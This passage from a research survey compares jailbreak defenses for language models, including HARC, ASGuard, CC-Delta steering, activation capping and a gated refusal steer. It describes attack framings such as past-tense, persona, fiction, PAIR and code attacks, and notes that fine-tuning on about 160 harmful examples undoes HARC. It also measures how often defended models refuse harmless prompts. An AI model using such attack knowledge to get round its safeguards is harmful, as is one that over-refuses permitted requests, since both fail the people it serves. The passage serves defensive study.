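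## Training and steering that tie harm recognition to refusal

If a model recognises harm but fails to refuse, its developers may be able to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal by further training or by editing activations while the model runs. A good fix should also work on framings the developers did not use to create it, and leave the model willing to answer harmless requests, including those framed as fiction or role-play.

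### Raising both signals on harmful requests

Chua and colleagues designed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) after finding that jailbreaks can lower the harm signal, the refusal signal or both. HARC fine-tunes the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, totaling about 1% of the model's size.

At a chosen layer, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the request's last token and the harm direction. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the response start and the refusal direction. The loss for a harmful request is

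$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each term is a hinge, which shrinks as the cosine rises and stays at zero once the cosine passes 0.5. For a harmless request, the loss penalises any positive cosine:

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

For example, a harmful request with cosines of 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal has a loss of 0 for harm and 0.4 for refusal, so training raises only its refusal signal. HARC applies the same losses to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using the harm and refusal directions for replies. This is meant to catch requests whose harm the model represents only while answering.

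Despite the method's name, no term in the loss compares the harm and refusal signals. Training raises each one separately, and a link can form only because both are meant to be high on harmful examples and low on harmless ones. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect, but the harm and refusal directions did become more alike in the trained layers and later ones.

HARC also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests. To protect ordinary ability, a further term compares the tuned model with the original on replies to harmless requests:

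$$L_{\text{KL}} = \text{average over reply tokens of } \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{tuned}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is zero when each possible next token has the same probability under both models. This term has ten times the weight of each other term because fine-tuning easily damages ordinary ability.

HARC chooses layers where harm and refusal have distinct directions but each concept keeps roughly the same direction from prompt to reply. With $v$ for prompt directions and $u$ for reply directions, the score is

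$$\big(1-|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v_{\text{ref}})|\big)\big(1-|\cos(u_{\text{harm}}, u_{\text{ref}})|\big)\,|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, u_{\text{harm}})|\,|\cos(v_{\text{ref}}, u_{\text{ref}})|.$$

Cosines of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6 would give a score of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.23. If the harm and refusal directions nearly coincided, with a cosine of 0.9 in both places, the score would be below 0.01. HARC recomputes the directions and scores every 200 steps because training changes the underlying activations.

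This procedure selected layers 25 to 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. But Chowdhury and colleagues could control refusal in that model mainly around layers 10 to 12, so the signals at layer 27 may partly reflect a refusal decision already made in earlier layers. HARC can still affect that decision because it adds matrices to the earlier layers too.

### Fewer successful attacks without more refusals

The comparison below covers several other kinds of safety training. Refusal fine-tuning uses HARC's training data without its direction losses or KL term. DPO trains a model to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones. Circuit Breakers moves the activations for harmful content away from their original values, and RepBend pushes activations towards safe ones. The attack score is the judge's average rating, rescaled from 0 to 1.

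| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: attack score | Llama: harmless XSTest prompts refused | Llama: ability | Qwen-2.5-7B: attack score | Qwen: harmless XSTest prompts refused | Qwen: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.668 | 0.632 | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.647 | 0.257 | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.645 | 0.324 | 16.5% | 0.703 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.666 | 0.509 | 5.7% | 0.701 |
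| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.551 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.462 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.670 | 0.133 | 2.6% | 0.717 |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 | 10.0% | 0.660 | 0.260 | 5.7% | 0.711 |

HARC cut the average attack score by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. The average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction-following and conversation barely changed. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts fell, so a general increase in refusals does not explain the lower attack scores.

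The direction losses account for only part of the improvement. On three of the attacks, training with only refusal examples and the KL term lowered Llama's average score from 0.492 to 0.233, and the full method lowered it to 0.120. Qwen's scores were 0.631, 0.400 and 0.173. The simpler training achieved about 70% of the reduction in Llama and half of it in Qwen.

Applying the losses to both prompt and reply didn't reduce attacks any more than applying them to the prompt alone. Chua and colleagues justify the combination by its lower over-refusal, but in Llama the rates of 3.5% and 3.9% differ by only about one prompt in 250.

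Larger models refused more harmless requests after HARC. In Qwen-2.5-72B, the attack score fell from 0.523 to 0.148, while refusals on CoCoNot, another test of over-refusal, rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. Llama-3.1-70B's attack score fell further, from 0.618 to 0.064, and its CoCoNot refusals rose less, from 2.0% to 7.4%.

### ASGuard and the heads linked to tense

Some models refuse a harmful request in the present tense but answer it in the past tense, when it resembles a question about history. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried to fix a model's response to this framing.

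To find the attention heads involved, Park and colleagues collected requests that a model refused only when phrased in the present tense and others that it refused in both tenses. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference between the two versions by multiplying the change in a component's output by the average gradient along a path between the two runs. This takes far less computation than patching every connection. They classified heads that appeared only when the attack succeeded as vulnerable, and found 11 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 to 10 in three other models.

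These heads are only loosely specialised for tense. In Llama, a probe on the best one distinguished past from present with 77% accuracy, and probes on some others did worse than chance. The selection method may also have picked heads that respond to the model's answer instead of the tense, because in the successful cases the past-tense run included a harmful answer and the present-tense run included a refusal.

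ASGuard multiplies each number in a vulnerable head's output $H$ by its own learned factor,

$$H' = H \odot s,$$

and trains the factors $s$ to make the model refuse past-tense attacks. It then fixes the factors, trains the model's own weights on refusals and finally removes the factors. With the vulnerable heads rescaled during training, the model should learn a way of refusing that does not depend on them.

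| Model | Past-tense attacks that succeed | Harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 8% | 28.9% → 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% → 8% | 12.9% → 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% → 19% | 70.5% → 88.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% → 9% | 43.5% → 69.2% |

OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless prompts that models often refuse. In three of the four models, refusals of these prompts rose by more percentage points than attack success fell. General-knowledge scores on MMLU stayed almost the same, but they are weak evidence of whether a model will answer a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

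Park and colleagues describe the repair as surgical, but their control with random heads only partly supports this. Applying the full procedure to ten random heads in Llama lowered attack success even further, to 5%, but made the model refuse 89.0% of harmless prompts. Choosing the right heads therefore wasn't necessary to stop the attack, although it seemed to limit the side effects.

Their overall score for balancing safety and usefulness also obscures how often a model refuses harmless prompts. A version of Qwen trained directly on refusals declined 98.5% of the harmless prompts but scored 58.7, almost the same as ASGuard's 58.8. Comparisons with rival methods depend on the set-up too. RepBend made Qwen refuse every harmless XSTest prompt in experiments by Chua and colleagues, but it slightly lowered the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard in those by Park and colleagues.

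After training, ten of Llama's 11 vulnerable heads no longer appeared in the circuit for the attack. Probes could still read tense from the strongest heads about as well as before. This is consistent with the training weakening the framing's influence on the answer without erasing the framing from the activations.

The tests did not examine harmless past-tense questions separately, so the results don't establish that the model now responds to the harmful task regardless of tense. A model that had learned to refuse alarming questions about the past would resist the attack just as well. The training and test requests also came from the same 100 harmful behaviours, so the low attack rates may not hold for new tasks.

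### Steering with sparse features

Steering at run time avoids retraining but has to work on requests its designers have not seen. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, developed a method called CC-Delta. It compares a harmful request's tokens in plain form with the same tokens inside a wrapper. With $z$ as an activation's sparse autoencoder features, the method computes for each request $i$

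$$d_i = \bar z_i^{\text{plain}} - \bar z_i^{\text{wrapped}},$$

where each bar is an average over the request's tokens. Because the words are identical, the difference comes from their context. Only wrapper text before the request can contribute to it.

CC-Delta keeps the features that shift consistently across requests and ranks them by the size of the shift relative to its variation. When the model runs, it adds the average shift $\Delta$ for the selected features, with strength $\alpha$:

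$$z' = z + \alpha\,(m \odot \Delta).$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for selected features and 0 for the rest. Converting features back to activations is a linear step, so steering this way is equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the activation, and the sparse features serve only to choose that vector. Effective steering often required tens or hundreds of features, which may explain why earlier attempts with a handful did poorly.

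On all four models tested, CC-Delta balanced safety and ability better than steering with an average difference in ordinary activations. Comparing the same tokens helped only when combined with the sparse features. In ordinary activation space, increasing the strength of the resulting steering vector did not make the model safer.

The main drawback was that instruction-following declined steadily as safety improved. This could affect harmless roleplay, because a persona is also an instruction. But Assogba and colleagues measured knowledge, instruction-following and the fluency of replies to harmful requests, so their main results do not show how often the steered models refused harmless requests.

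### Capping movement away from the Assistant

Activation capping, from Lu and colleagues, changes an activation only if it falls too far from the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis. With $v$ as the axis scaled to length one and $\tau$ as the minimum allowed component, the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0).$$

If the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3 along the axis to an activation whose component is 2 and leaves one whose component is 7 unchanged. Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token in 8 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. The best settings, which they chose using the jailbreak results, cut harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with little effect on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

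In one conversation, Qwen received a jailbreak prompt to act as an information broker involved in insider trading. With capping, the model still took the role but refused to answer harmful questions or suggested ethical alternatives. This single example shows that a model can keep a character without carrying out the character's harmful tasks, though the character was not harmless.

Capping could still make harmless characters blander. Lu and colleagues set the minimum close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies, and the average role lies below that by construction. The cap would pull a harmless "angel" back about as far as a "demon". The benchmarks didn't measure how well capped models play harmless roles.

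### Raising refusal while lowering a persona

Bosco and Srinivasan combined steering with a harm detector that scores each prompt once. If the detector flags the prompt, a gate adds the refusal direction to the activations throughout the reply. For roleplay attacks, a two-direction version also suppresses the direction that the persona wrapper adds.

| Edit to roleplay attacks on Falcon-Mamba-7B | Attack success |
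|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Suppress the persona | 79.5% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% |
| Both | 17.5% |

When the gate only strengthened refusal, many replies began with a disclaimer and some then returned to the harmful task. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute this to the persona, which is still in the prompt and can regain its influence as the model writes. In Mistral-7B, the two-direction gate lowered attack success only from 86.0% to 51.0%. In a separate Mistral test, strengthening refusal alone raised attack success from 63.5% to 78.0%.

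The detector prevented most of the harm to ordinary use. Without it, steering made Falcon-Mamba refuse 86% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 12% with the detector or with no defence at all. But once a detector has flagged a prompt, the system could return a fixed refusal instead of steering. In a separate test, a fixed refusal blocked as many attacks as the gate, with nearly the same over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard (47.5%, against 46.3% for the gate). For roleplay, a fixed refusal would probably do better than the gate, because the single-direction gate had the same 30% attack success with and without the detector, which suggests that the detector was flagging nearly all the attacks. The gate is therefore more useful as evidence about persona and refusal than as a defence.

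Bosco and Srinivasan also tested the detector on harmless requests in jailbreak templates. In Falcon-Mamba, it flagged 78% of them at first and none after they added such requests to its training data. The same change corrected the detectors in both transformers, which had flagged every one of these requests. The change failed at one of the two places tested in Zamba2, a hybrid model.

### Framings the repairs were not built on

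HARC has the best evidence of working on new framings without more refusals of harmless requests, at least in the smaller models. Its training data contained none of the test attacks. These are the attack scores before and after HARC:

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.728 → 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.637 → 0.010 |
| Automatic rewriting (PAIR) | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.748 → 0.140 |
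| Code | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 |

The nested-fiction result is promising for story framings, but the comparison leaves out DAN, the persona attack that helped motivate the method. It also includes no harmless requests in the same fictional framings, so it doesn't show whether HARC treats harmless fiction differently.

HARC remains weak against code attacks. Chua and colleagues argue that its losses barely affect these prompts because the prompts' activations are nearly perpendicular to the harm and refusal directions. However, at a given activation length, the gradient of a cosine is largest when two vectors are perpendicular, so the losses would produce large gradients on code attacks if the training data included them. A likelier reason is that HARC's training data contained no code attacks and training on other harmful requests did not generalize to them. Adding code attacks to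 the training data, with harmless code requests as a control, would test this.

ASGuard also reduced the success of attacks that don't rely on tense. After the Llama model was repaired against past-tense attacks, optimised-suffix attacks succeeded 1% of the time, down from 15%, and attacks written as formal logic succeeded 15% of the time, down from 30%. Yet of the four heads that Park and colleagues linked to suffix attacks and the two they linked to logic attacks, only one was also linked to tense attacks. A broader tendency to refuse explains this transfer more easily than the repair of particular heads does, especially since refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled.

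CC-Delta learned from five wrappers and also worked on a sixth, on rewritten requests and on PAIR, which adapts its prompts to the model's replies. This is good evidence of transfer, but without over-refusal results we can't tell how much of the effect comes from a general push towards refusing. Capping uses an axis built from ordinary roles rather than jailbreaks, so it should work on many unfamiliar personas, but it has no obvious way to stop attacks that don't change the persona. The two-direction gate transfers least well, since the persona edit failed on Zamba2 and RWKV-6.

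Of these repairs, only CC-Delta and the gate's detector were tested against attacks that adapt to the defended model. Chua and colleagues tested HARC only against fixed prompts. They also found that someone with access to the weights could undo it by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples, while Circuit Breakers remained partly effective until about 400. HARC changes only a small part of the activations, which helps preserve the model's ordinary abilities but also makes the repair easier to remove.
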